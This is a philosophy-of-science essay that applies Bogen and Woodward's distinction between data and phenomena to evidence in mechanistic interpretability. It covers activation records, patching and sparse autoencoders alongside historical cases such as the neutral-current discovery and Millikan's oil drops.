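# Bogen and Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena, applied to interpretability evidence

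## What interpretability researchers record, and why neutral observation is in doubt

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, so researchers have to work out its computation afterwards by inspecting and altering the numbers inside it. They state their findings mostly as claims about features, which are properties that a network represents, and circuits, which are connected components that together carry out a particular computation. Researchers do not observe features or circuits directly, but infer them from stored numbers and from experiments on single components.

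In 1988 James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data, the local and messy records that one experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable facts that scientists use data to detect. They held that this detection can be reliable even though no observation is free of theory. To judge whether the same holds for research on neural networks, we need to know what the records contain and how researchers make them.

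### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that consists of a stack of similar layers. The software first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then go through the layers in order. Attention modules in each layer carry information between positions in the text: with the prompt "The capital of France is", attention is how anything about "France" gets to the final position, where the next word has to come out. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the list that came in, so a running total travels up through the network. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as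 follows, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output but before the MLP has added its own. After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

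The stream at any depth equals the starting list plus the sum of all contributions so far. This makes experiments on single components practical, because a researcher can isolate the contribution of one attention module or one MLP and test what happens without it.

An activation is a number that a unit inside the network computes for a given input. An activation record, also called an "activation dump", is a stored set of activations from chosen places in the network on chosen inputs. These records get large quickly. In a small network with 12 layers and a list of 768 numbers at each token position, recording the residual stream after every layer for a ten-token prompt produces 12 × 10 × 768 = 92,160 numbers. The record identifies each number by its input, layer, position and coordinate, but doesn't include what the number relates to, such as France.

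### Ablation, patching and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can check what information a record of activations contains by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict, for example, whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network represents or uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers have to intervene.

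The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how much worse the network does at some task. A large drop in performance suggests the component matters. But one neuron often helps encode several unrelated things, so removing it disturbs more than the function under study.

Activation patching is more selective and takes three runs of the network. In Millière and Buckner's example, the first run uses the prompt "The capital of France is", and the researcher stores the activations. The second run uses "The capital of Germany is", and the network answers "Berlin". The third run repeats the Germany prompt, but the researcher replaces one component's activations with those stored from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information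 that affects the answer. One such replacement on one pair of prompts is a patching run, and it gives one number, such as the probability of "Paris" or the gap between the logits of "Paris" and "Berlin". Researchers repeat this over many components to find the ones that affect the answer most.

Sparse autoencoders are small networks, separate from the one under study, that researchers train to rewrite its activations in a form people can read more easily. The autoencoder approximates an activation list h as Dz, where D is a large learned set of directions (the dictionary) and z gives the strength of each direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and, in the standard version, adds a penalty λ‖z‖₁ that pushes most entries of z to zero, so each activation list becomes a sum of a few directions. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as the list has coordinates.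 With 768 coordinates and an expansion factor of 8, it has 6,144. Some directions are "dead", meaning they almost never become active, and Barez and colleagues put their share at up to 10–50% in a poorly tuned autoencoder. For each of the others, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which that direction is most active and proposes a label, such as "French cities".

### Features and circuits

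The word "feature" has two uses in this literature. Millière and Buckner define features as human-interpretable properties of the input that the model represents. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. The colour red is a feature under the first definition, while under the second the feature is the structure in the network's activations associated with red.

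Some papers use "feature" in both senses. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two founding works of the field. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", where the features are in the network, but also described neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", where the features are in the picture. To separate the two senses, the essay uses a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a dog's head.

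The distinction matters for evidence because an activation record contains, at most, vehicles. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that something further has to settle whether a given vehicle represents cats, dogs or cat-shaped things, and philosophers do not agree on what that is. A sensible convention is to use "feature" for a property that a network is said to represent, and to identify the feature with a direction where the evidence allows. The feature label, meaning the words a researcher attaches, should be kept separate from both the feature and the direction, because it nearly always implies more than anyone has measured.

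"Circuit" is less ambiguous. One can draw a network's computation as a graph whose nodes are components (attention heads, MLPs, or features) and whose edges show where information flows. A circuit is a part of that graph that carries out a particular computation. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. After "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head matches the second "cat" to the first, attends to the "sat" that followed it, and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a dataset of prompts, while others trace how a network reached its answer to one prompt. Researchers call both results circuits, though the second is a much narrower claim.

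### Three forms of theory-ladenness

The doubt about neutral observation is older than any of these methods. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), "There is a sense, then, in which seeing is a 'theory-laden' undertaking", meaning that what we already know about a thing shapes how we observe it. Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962 and added that what people see depends on what earlier experience has taught them to see. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (Evolving Thoughts, 2011) quotes both passages and fairly criticizes them as vague.

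In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), an investigator uses a thermometer reading as evidence of a patient's temperature. The reading supports her conclusion only if an instrument of this kind, used in this way, tracks body temperature, whether or not she has ever thought about that assumption. Without some such assumption, the number she recorded can't be interpreted as a temperature.

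Theory can influence observation in at least three places, and they call for different remedies. It can shape what people perceive. When psychologists briefly showed subjects a black four of hearts, the subjects reported an ordinary card and described it correctly only after repeated exposures. Kuhn concluded that observers with different concepts do not have the same visual experience. In the physicist Hans Pettersson's laboratory, assistants reported faint flashes on a screen, which they took as signs of particles from disintegrating atoms. James Chadwick, visiting from a rival laboratory, secretly alternated the normal set-up with one in which no particle could hit the screen, and the assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate. Expectation had probably shaped the reports, but this simple check exposed the problem, and both sides accepted the result.

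Theory also shapes the words of a report. An investigator looking at a feverish patient's skin may describe it as "red spots", "measles symptoms" or "measles", which commit the investigator to very different claims. Feature labels have the same problem. A researcher could report the same record as "direction 4,012 is active on these fifty texts" or "the network is thinking about deception".

The third form concerns which records to trust. On 16 April 1912 Robert Millikan, who was measuring the charge of the electron with drops of oil, wrote "Publish" next to the data for one drop. He then calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or his reason for leaving it out. His expectation of the answer, rather than his eyesight or vocabulary, decided what counted as a good reading. Of the three forms, this is probably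 the greatest threat to interpretability, because a researcher can produce thousands of patching runs in an afternoon and has to decide which to believe.

Theory-ladenness does not by itself imply relativism, and Feser (2025) reads Hanson himself as showing this. An observation can depend on an assumption that is true, as the thermometer assumption usually is.

### The choices behind the numbers

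Recording activations avoids most of the worry that observers' perception isn't neutral, because a computer stores the values, nobody has to judge them by eye, and anyone with the same network and prompt can reproduce them. Some of the problem remains, because researchers first choose the inputs, where in the network to read, what replacement to use, and what to measure.

The two prompts in the France and Germany experiment differ in one word, so patching can detect only activations that differ between the two runs. A component that helps the network recognise a question about capitals may do the same thing in both runs. Patching it would then change nothing, even though the network could not answer without it. If the France prompt were instead paired with "The largest river in France is", patching would identify other components. The choice of prompts therefore reflects a prior view about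 which part of the task needs explaining.

The choice of where in a network to record is not neutral either. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts, because individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore have to choose what to treat as a unit. Kuhn made a similar point about pendulums: an Aristotelian would have recorded the stone's weight, the height it was raised to and the time it took to come to rest, while Galileo attended to the radius, the angle and the time per swing. The comparison is a little unfair to interpretability, since a researcher who changes her mind about the right unit can usually run the network again.

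Replacement values differ in what they preserve. Setting a component to zero may put the network in a state that never arises in ordinary use, so any damage may come from that unusual state rather than from losing the component's function. Using the component's average activation avoids some of this problem, and using its activations from a run on another prompt keeps everything the two prompts share. The choice of measure can also change the result. A patch that raises the logits of "Paris" and "Berlin" equally and leaves all others unchanged increases the probability of "Paris" but not the difference between the two logits, so researchers will record an effect only if they measure the probability.

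Sparse autoencoders require further choices. Researchers set the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and different settings produce more or fewer features, finer or coarser. Williams and colleagues note that the field has no principled basis for preferring one such decomposition. The method also depends on theory, because it represents activations as sums of directions, which suits the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues count that hypothesis among several that remain unproven, and they list counterexamples. If the field abandoned it, the stored activations would remain, and so would the outcome of every patching run, described as a change in a logit after a certain replacement. It is much less clear that the features would remain, or the circuits that have features as their nodes. If no observation is neutral, something else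 has to keep the evidence stable when theories of the network change.

Bogen and Woodward argue that data must be reliable but need not be neutral. Data are reliable when investigators have controlled error and rival causes well enough for the data to support the claim. Woodward adds that when a theory helps to produce its own evidence, that evidence must still be able to contradict the theory. For example, Millikan assumed that charge comes in fixed units, but his experiment could still have shown that it does not.

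Another answer is to look for readings that rival theories can share. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier to test gases by mixing two of them over water and noting the water level. Priestley believed the change in level measured phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to give off. Lavoisier came to believe that it measured oxygen, but he kept reporting the same levels. Researchers who disagree about a network might likewise agree on its activation records, though agreement on the water level did not settle what the level measured.

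Doboszewski and Elder, writing about black-hole astrophysics in 2025, accept that data processing relies on theory and propose ways to limit the harm. Researchers can loosen an assumption and widen the error bars by the amount the result changes, compare the data with specific rival theories, or look for independent evidence. For neural networks, this would mean repeating a circuit analysis with other prompts, replacements and measures, and reporting how much the results vary.

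Williams and colleagues question the other answers' assumption that a network has one correct decomposition, which a good enough method would find. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which level is the real one, and on this view different decompositions of a network may suit different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception. Two autoencoders can then divide up the same concept differently without either being wrong. This helps Bogen and Woodward's account because unstable features are no longer a problem for it, but it also conflicts with their account, in which a phenomenon is supposed to exist whatever the investigator's purpose.

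## Bogen and Woodward's case for reliable evidence without neutral observation

The idea that a phenomenon exists whatever the investigator's purpose goes back to Bogen and Woodward's *Saving the Phenomena* (1988). Bogen and Woodward reject an assumption that the positivists shared with many of their critics, that scientific theories predict and explain what people observe. If that assumption were true, theory-laden observation would be a serious problem, because scientists would be testing their theories against reports that the same theories had shaped. Bogen and Woodward hold that theories explain phenomena, which scientists mostly infer rather than see, and that the quality of the inference usually depends much less on perception than on matters like shielding, sample size and faulty equipment.

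### The melting point of lead

Bogen and Woodward argue that nobody observes that lead melts at 327 degrees C, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel had given as an example of a law about observable things. To find the melting point, an investigator can put powdered lead in a thin tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and write down the reading when the tube changes colour. Repeating this with the same thermometer and sample gives slightly different readings, because there is always a small gap between the lead and the sensor and no observer can catch the exact moment melting begins. The readings are the data, and the melting point is the phenomenon. The published value, such as 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, comes from the mean of the readings and need not equal any of them.

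A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about 327 °C. It cannot explain why one reading came out at 327.9, because that also depended on the purity of the sample, the state of the thermometer, the way the investigator applied and read it, and much else. Woodward condensed the point into a formula in 2011, when he restated and defended the argument:

d_i = f(M, u_i)

Here d_i is a single reading, M is the melting point, u_i stands for all the other causes that affected that reading, and f is how M and u_i combine to produce it. The investigator has the readings and wants M, but does not know the u_i and may know little about f.

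An investigator can estimate the true value from the readings by making some general assumptions about the errors, without knowing the size or cause of any particular error. In the simplest case the other causes just add to or subtract from the true value M, so that each reading is d_i = M + u_i, and the mean of n readings equals M plus the mean of the errors. If the errors are independent, roughly equal in size and as likely to be positive as negative, they mostly cancel, and the mean tends to get closer to M as readings accumulate. Its standard error, the usual measure of how far off it is likely to be, is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the readings. For example, twenty-five readings with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C give a standard error of 0.1 °C.

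The mean stops being a good estimate when the errors are mostly in one direction. Suppose the investigator heats the lead steadily and always notices the colour change a moment late. Every reading is too high, and so is the mean of a thousand readings, even though its standard error is tiny. A different method might expose the mistake, as might a trial on a metal whose melting point is well established, but more data will not. So the inference rests on assumptions about the measuring procedure, which someone with no theory of why lead melts can check.

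### What separates data from phenomena

Data depend heavily on the apparatus and the people using it. Bogen and Woodward describe two studies of what the brain's frontal lobes do. Brenda Milner tested patients whose surgeons had removed frontal tissue, and her data were test scores and the surgeons' drawings of what they had cut out. Hans-Lukas Teuber tested patients with gunshot wounds and used X-rays of their skulls. Some of the surgeons may have drawn what they remembered seeing and others what they believed they had removed, and a bored patient may have scored badly for no neurological reason. Milner concluded that frontal damage makes it hard to give up a strategy that isn't working. If she was right, the patients should also have this difficulty in daily life, outside the card-sorting test.

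A single item of data results from many causes that happened to meet in one laboratory, whereas a phenomenon results from a manageably small set of factors that can come together in many places. Phenomena therefore recur, and a general theory has some prospect of explaining them. In *Data and Phenomena*, Woodward (1989) compares the investigator's task to detecting a signal in a sea of noise.

Because a phenomenon is not specific to one apparatus, researchers should be able to detect it by procedures that produce quite different data. Bogen and Woodward therefore say that researchers should suspect an artifact if a supposed phenomenon appears in only one specialised body of data, or if its characteristics change greatly with the method of detection. Woodward adds that a real effect should become easier to detect as the controls improve. In telepathy research, the claimed signal has instead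 become weaker as experimenters have tightened their procedures.

Bogen and Woodward admit that their distinction has borderline cases. They take phenomena to be part of the world rather than of our way of describing it, but it does not matter to them whether a given phenomenon is an object, an event, a process or a state. They present the distinction as a description of what scientists do, not as a proof of realism, and leave room for an anti-realist to describe the same practice in other terms.

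When Bogen and Woodward claim that theories do not explain data, they use "explain" in a demanding sense. They mean systematic explanation, a detailed account of how a fact depends on general factors, preferably ones that also account for other facts. Maxwell and Boltzmann explained the ideal gas law in this sense by deriving an approximation to it from assumptions about the speeds of gas molecules and the laws governing their collisions. It is true that gases obey the law because of how their molecules interact, but saying only that does not explain the law scientifically. Bogen and Woodward accept that naming one cause of an item of data explains it in a weaker sense. But they deny that anyone can usually explain a single thermometer reading systematically, or would learn much from doing so.

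### Neutral currents at CERN

Their main example is the discovery of neutral-current interactions in 1973 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Neutrinos are uncharged particles that interact with matter so rarely that most pass straight through the Earth. When one hits a proton or neutron, it usually turns into a muon, a charged particle like the electron but heavier, and produces a shower of other particles called hadrons. Physicists call this a charged-current interaction. A theory developed in the late 1960s by Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam, among others, predicted that the neutrino would sometimes remain a neutrino, in a neutral-current interaction.

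Few physicists expected this. Galison's history of the discovery, *First neutral-current experiments* (1983), quotes a widely used 1969 textbook with a section called "Absence of Neutral Lepton Currents". Dieter Haidt, a member of the CERN team, recalls in *The discovery of the weak neutral currents* (2004) that nobody mentioned them at a two-day planning meeting in 1968. The team was going to fire neutrinos into Gargamelle, a large tank of liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles, and photograph the results. Under the accepted theory, every neutrino interaction produced a muon, so the staff who sorted the photographs put events with hadrons and no muon into a separate category and attributed them to stray neutrons. When the new theory made the question urgent in 1972, the team could look for neutral currents in that category straight away.

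This is a fairly bad case of theory shaping observation, because the sorting rules had a false theory built into them. It did little lasting harm. The theory had determined the category's name, but the tracks were still on the film, and the team could re-examine them with a different question in mind.

In the discovery paper, *Observation of Neutrino-Like Interactions Without Muon or Electron*, Hasert, Kabe and colleagues (1973) analysed 83,000 pictures taken with a neutrino beam and 207,000 taken with antineutrinos. They counted an event as a neutral-current candidate only if no track in it could be a muon. They found 102 candidates and 428 charged-current events in the neutrino pictures, and 64 candidates and 148 charged-current events in the antineutrino pictures. Bogen and Woodward's figure of roughly 100 candidates in 290,000 photographs therefore seems to leave out the antineutrino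 candidates.

But neutrons could produce identical pictures. Neutrinos also struck the shielding and equipment around the chamber, releasing a large and unknown number of neutrons. A neutron has no charge and leaves no track, so when one entered the chamber and hit a nucleus, the photograph showed a shower of hadrons with no muon. Bogen and Woodward stress that the physicists could not derive the number of these neutrons from fundamental theory. That number depended on features of the beam and the equipment that nobody could measure directly or fully understand, and the calculation would have needed a theory of the strong nuclear force that did not yet exist.

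The team needed only an upper limit on the neutron background, and part of its evidence came from the photographs. Sometimes a neutrino interacted visibly inside the chamber and released a neutron that then struck something else in the same picture. These "associated events" showed how often neutrino interactions produce neutrons that reach a second collision. There were 15 in the neutrino pictures and 12 in the antineutrino pictures. A Monte Carlo calculation, which simulates many random cases and counts the outcomes, gave about 0.7 background events for each associated event. That makes 10 or 11 false candidates among the 102 in the neutrino pictures, and about 8 among the 64 in the antineutrino pictures. For neutrons to account for all the candidates, the ratio of background to associated events would have to be 6.8 in the neutrino pictures and 5.3 in the antineutrino pictures. A cruder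 estimate, which assumed that neutrons and neutrinos were in equilibrium throughout the chamber and shielding, put the ratio below 1.

Bogen and Woodward also cite where the candidates appeared in the chamber. Neutrons entering from outside should cause most of their collisions near the walls, but the candidates were spread fairly evenly. This argument was weaker at the time than they suggest. Haidt reports that he and his colleague Jack Fry objected to it within the team. The neutrino beam was wide enough to strike the magnet coils around the chamber, so neutrons would have entered evenly from the sides as well. Fast neutrons also set off cascades, in which one collision releases further fast particles, so the background could reach much further than a single neutron travels.

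Fry and Haidt spent several months modelling the chamber, coils, shielding, beam and cascades. According to Haidt's slides for a talk in Paris (Haidt 2018), they started from the worst case, in which every candidate was background, and took the energy lost in each collision from existing data on protons. By July 1973 they had concluded that neutrons explained only a small fraction of the candidates. The team later fired protons of fixed momentum into the chamber and saw cascades that matched the prediction.

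This history supports Bogen and Woodward's main point, because the physicists bounded the background without a fundamental theory of it and without establishing the cause of any single photograph. It gives less support to the suggestion that explanation played little part. Fry and Haidt built a detailed causal model of how neutrons travelled through this particular equipment, and the result remained in doubt until they did. The model was trustworthy because its inputs were measurements and others could test its predictions separately.

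Hasert and colleagues wrote that the events could come from neutral currents, but also from some other penetrating particle or from a heavy particle that decays mainly into hadrons. The photographs established that neutrinos, or something that behaved like them, were producing events without muons. Attributing those events to neutral currents took further evidence.

Some of it came from an American group at what is now Fermilab that used electronic detectors instead of a bubble chamber. Their problem was that muons could leave the apparatus at wide angles before reaching the muon detector, which made ordinary charged-current events look like neutral ones. To catch more of these muons, the group moved the detector closer and replaced four feet of iron shielding with 13 inches of steel. The neutral currents then seemed to disappear. The group took some time to realise that hadrons were getting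 through the thinner shield and registering as muons. One of the experimenters later explained that the original iron had been so thick so that nobody would have to calculate what happened inside it.

The agreement between the two laboratories is strong evidence because their instruments had different faults. But the two groups' work was less independent than their instruments were. Woodward notes that when the Americans first announced neutral currents, they knew CERN was about to do the same, and that this influenced them.

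### Reliability without an explanation of the data

Bogen and Woodward conclude that to get reliable data, researchers need to control for confounding factors (other causes that could produce the same data), test their equipment empirically, and use sound methods to reduce and analyse what it records. None of these steps generally requires a systematic explanation of the data.

Often the best way to control a confounder is to keep it out. To detect neutrinos from the sun, the chemist Ray Davis used a tank of cleaning fluid a mile underground, in which neutrinos occasionally turned chlorine into a radioactive form of argon. Cosmic rays produce the same argon, and at the surface they would have produced too much of it for any calculation to correct. Davis tested his method of collecting the argon by releasing a known number of argon atoms into the apparatus, and he recovered the expected share.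 Woodward calls this calibration. Physicists at CERN did something similar in 1983 when they restarted an experiment after the Christmas break. Before using it to search for the Z boson, the particle responsible for neutral currents, they checked that it still detected the W boson, which they had discovered the year before.

Researchers may even choose a process they understand less well because it gives them better statistics. Neutral currents can also occur when a neutrino scatters off an electron, and photographs of this are almost free of background. One experimenter recalled in CERN Courier that the first such event convinced him, because he expected fewer than 0.01 false events in the 100,000 pictures examined by then. Over the next year the team went through 14 times as much film and found two more. Three events could hardly establish a new process, so both laboratories relied mainly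 on collisions with protons and neutrons, which were messier and less well understood but much more common.

Data can be unusable even when we know how a phenomenon causes them. A faulty balance gives a wrong weight, even though the object on the pan partly explains the reading. Physicists understood in principle how W and Z bosons would leave traces in a bubble chamber, but finding one would have meant searching many millions of photographs, so CERN used electronic detectors.

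The same reasoning applies to data that are not evidence of anything. Some defenders of telepathy research have complained that its critics offer no unified explanation of the results, only a mixture of possible fraud, unconscious cues and poor statistics. Bogen and Woodward reply that the critics do not need one, only to show that the experiments failed to rule these causes out. Until someone establishes a phenomenon, nothing needs a systematic explanation. This seems right, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims to have found something.

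Bogen and Woodward accept only part of the objection that all evidence works by inference to the best explanation, so that trusting a photograph already involves explaining it. They agree that if a photograph is evidence of neutral currents, then neutral currents must be among its causes, and the investigator must be able to rule out rival causes such as neutrons. But they deny that we should believe a hypothesis because it would explain the data so well if it were true. The team at CERN argued that there were too few neutrons to have produced the events in the photographs, not that neutral currents explained them most elegantly.

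If reliability depended on having the correct theory of how the data arose, every major change of theory would put old evidence in doubt. Bogen and Woodward say that this seldom happens and count that in favour of their account, but they offer few historical cases for such a broad claim. The best is probably the bubble chamber, which Donald Glaser invented in 1952–53. He and others at first thought that bubbles formed because electric charges repelled one another. Physicists were already using the chamber for research before a correct explanation, based on heat deposited by the passing particle, appeared in 1958. The earlier findings remained accepted after the theory changed. Microscopes have a similar history.

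### What happens to theory-laden perception

On this account the dispute over neutral observation matters much less than Kuhn and Hanson supposed. Neutrinos do not reflect light, so nobody's expectations could make them visible. An experimenter in Davis's project saw flashes on a screen and inferred a rate of neutrino emission from them. The neutrinos were among the distant causes of the flashes, but we do not see every cause of what we see, just as, in Bogen and Woodward's example, you cannot see our grandfathers by looking at us. In *'Saving the Phenomena' and Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen (2009) extends the argument to instruments. He argues that scientists have to accept causal mechanisms that they can detect from data, even when neither their senses nor their equipment register those mechanisms.

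Bogen and Woodward object that calling the mean of a set of thermometer readings a "theory-laden observation" does not help us judge whether it is a good estimate. When perception affects reliability, as with the flashes that Pettersson's assistants reported in Vienna, the remedy is to test the observers under controlled conditions, and a general theory of observation would not have replaced that test.

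Bogen and Woodward's argument deals well with worries about what people see, but less well with the decision about which results to keep. They raise the question of when one may discard data but give no rule. Woodward, drawing on the historian Allan Franklin, says that Millikan's results were convincing partly because he claimed that every drop gave a whole multiple of the same charge. Such agreement would be very hard to produce by accident, but it loses its value as evidence if the investigator leaves out drops that disagree, as Millikan did.

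### Woodward's corrections of 2011

In his 2011 restatement, Woodward withdrew some of the original claims. He and Bogen had written that theories "typically" cannot predict or systematically explain data, and he now thought "typically" was too strong. Their argument requires only that scientists can often show that data are reliable even when they have no such explanation, and the bubble chamber shows that this is possible.

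He also accepted that some phenomena are observable. For example, anyone can see that ice floats on water, which is a stable and general fact. The 1988 paper had said only that most phenomena are not observable, but it emphasized the contrast between visible data and invisible phenomena so heavily that a reader could think phenomena are unobservable by definition. Something is a phenomenon because it recurs and does not depend on one apparatus.

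The most important correction concerns background assumptions. Woodward makes explicit that data never support a conclusion about a phenomenon by themselves. Every such inference has the form

evidence + empirical assumptions → conclusion

In the case of lead, the evidence is the set of readings, the assumption is that the errors cancel, and the conclusion is the melting point. Carbon-14 dating, one of Woodward's examples, shows how much a conclusion can depend on assumptions. Living things take in radioactive carbon-14, and after they die the amount falls by half about every 5,730 years. If a piece of wood contains a quarter as much as living wood, the amount has halved twice and the wood is roughly 11,500 years old. The measurement gives only the proportion of carbon-14. To calculate the age, researchers must also assume that the wood started with about the same proportion as living wood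 has now, that the rate of decay is constant, and that no newer carbon has got into the sample. None of these assumptions explains why carbon-14 decays, and researchers can check them separately, for example against tree rings of known age.

Admitting these assumptions weakens the claim to independence from theory, since some of them may come from theories that later turn out to be wrong. Some critics go further and argue that theories or investigators' choices determine what the phenomena are. In Woodward's version, the assumptions must be true or nearly true, and the investigator must have some reason to believe them that does not depend on the conclusion.

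His other example, the smoothing of brain scans, shows that this can be hard to arrange. A scanner records a noisy signal from each of many thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, and researchers commonly replace each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. If the noise varies independently from block to block while real activity extends over several blocks, averaging reduces the noise and keeps most of the signal. If the active region is smaller than the area of averaging, smoothing can make its signal too weak to detect, and it can also make two neighbouring regions look like one. The assumption behind averaging the lead readings was about the thermometer and its user, whereas this one is partly about the brain, and the size of the active regions may be among the things the researcher is trying to find out.

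## Treating activations and patching runs as data, and features and circuits as phenomena

Bogen and Woodward's frontal-lobe example is the closest their paper comes to an interpretability experiment. Milner and Teuber studied what the frontal lobes do by testing people with frontal-lobe damage, much as researchers now ablate part of a neural network and test what is left. Both compared their patients with people who had no such damage, on tests that included card sorting, visual search and orientation tasks. Milner concluded that frontal damage made it hard to give up a failing strategy, while Teuber thought it impaired the coordination of movement with the senses.

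### Brain damage and ablation

A researcher who ablates part of a network has more control than Milner or Teuber had at almost every step. She knows exactly which numbers she set to zero, while they had to judge from drawings and X-rays which tissue was missing. She can also undo the ablation at any time and run the same prompts with and without the component, so the network can serve as its own control. Milner and Teuber had to compare their patients with other people, who differed from the patients in many ways besides the injury.

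This control does not settle what the missing part did. Milner and Teuber disagreed partly because a patient can do badly on a test for many reasons. Psychologists later found that damage elsewhere in the brain can also lower scores on the card-sorting test, and that the test picks out frontal damage only if the tester controls for language and visual search problems. In *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, a 1971 lecture, Teuber (1972) divided the subject into questions of "where", "when", "what" and "how", and reported considerable progress on "where" and "when". Ablation in a neural network is also mainly a way to answer "where". If performance falls, the component mattered to the task, but it may have stored a fact, moved information between positions, or just kept the residual stream in a range that later layers can handle.

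The size of the fall can mislead as well, because the rest of the system reacts to the damage. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region of the bird's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird recovers. They explain that sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so the immediate effect makes the region look more important than it is. Ablation in language models can cause the opposite error. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that when they removed attention heads, later components partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied between inputs. A head could therefore contribute a good deal to the model's output even though removing it has little effect.

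Bogen and Woodward say that if the frontal lobes have a distinctive function, researchers should be able to detect it with many different tests. Any single test is a compromise. Milner and Teuber used standard tests such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test because other investigators could give and score them in the same way, but the data came from a very artificial situation. Interpretability researchers accept a similar compromise when they write hundreds of prompts from one template.

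### A patching experiment with invented numbers

One common template has two names, one of which appears twice. In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes such sentences, and identified a circuit of attention heads. The numbers below are invented, but the procedure is usual.

The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent network continues with "Mary". The researcher measures the gap between the two names, meaning the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and gets 3.0. She then makes a corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary". The sensible answer is now "John", and the gap is −3.0. Finally she runs the corrupted prompt again with one attention head's activations replaced by those from the clean run, and the gap rises to 1.2. The effect of the patch is the share of the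 distance between the corrupted and the clean result that it covers:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.2 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 4.2 / 6.0 = 0.70

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the result, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Dividing by the full difference between the corrupted and clean results allows comparison across prompts, even when the network starts out more confident on some than on others.

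Nine more prompts with other names, places and objects give ten effects in all: 0.70, 0.55, 0.62, 0.81, 0.48, 0.66, 0.74, 0.59, 0.51 and 0.64. Their mean is 0.63 and their standard deviation is about 0.10, so the standard error is 0.10/√10, or about 0.03. In Bogen and Woodward's terms, the stored activations and the ten effects are data. A candidate phenomenon is that this head carries much of the information the network uses to choose between the names. No single run is enough to show this, just as no single thermometer reading is enough to show that lead melts at 327 °C.

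Now suppose the researcher corrupts the prompts by replacing the second "John" with a third name, "Paul", instead of swapping the names, so that neither Mary nor John appears twice. The network, the head, the clean prompts and the formula all stay the same, but the mean effect is now 0.30. With a thousand prompts and a similar spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.003, but the means would still be close to 0.63 and 0.30.

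The gap could have a good explanation. Swapping the names changes which name is repeated but leaves a repetition for other parts of the network to detect, while using a third name removes the repetition. If later layers use this head's output only when another component has detected a repeated name, the patch will have much less effect with the third name. The head would then have a real function that neither 0.63 nor 0.30 describes well.

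### Record, pattern and label

The mapping so far treats activation records and patching runs alike, but they are different kinds of evidence. Barez and colleagues distinguish methods that only describe a network, and so yield correlations, from methods that intervene in it and can show causes. A stored activation belongs to the descriptive kind and a patching run to the interventional kind. Either can support claims of very different strength, as these invented examples show:

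| | About a feature | About a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Direction 4,012 had the value 7.3 at the last word of this text | Patching this head on this prompt moved the gap from −3.0 to 1.2 |
| Recurring pattern | Direction 4,012 is strongly active on most texts in which someone lies, including texts nobody used to find it | Patching this head has a mean effect of about 0.6 on prompts of this type when the researcher swaps the names |
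| Label | "Deception" | "The head that finds the repeated name" |

Woodward's formula, in which evidence and empirical assumptions together support a conclusion, applies twice here. A researcher who infers a recurring pattern from records has to assume that the inputs she tried resemble those she did not, and that the method did not create the effect. She needs different assumptions to get from the pattern to the label. Direction 4,012 might respond to courtroom vocabulary, which often appears in texts about lying, instead of to lying. Or it might be active whenever a character holds a false belief, whether or not anyone has lied. Finding it active on another thousand texts about lying would not rule out either possibility, because it would be active on them in both cases.

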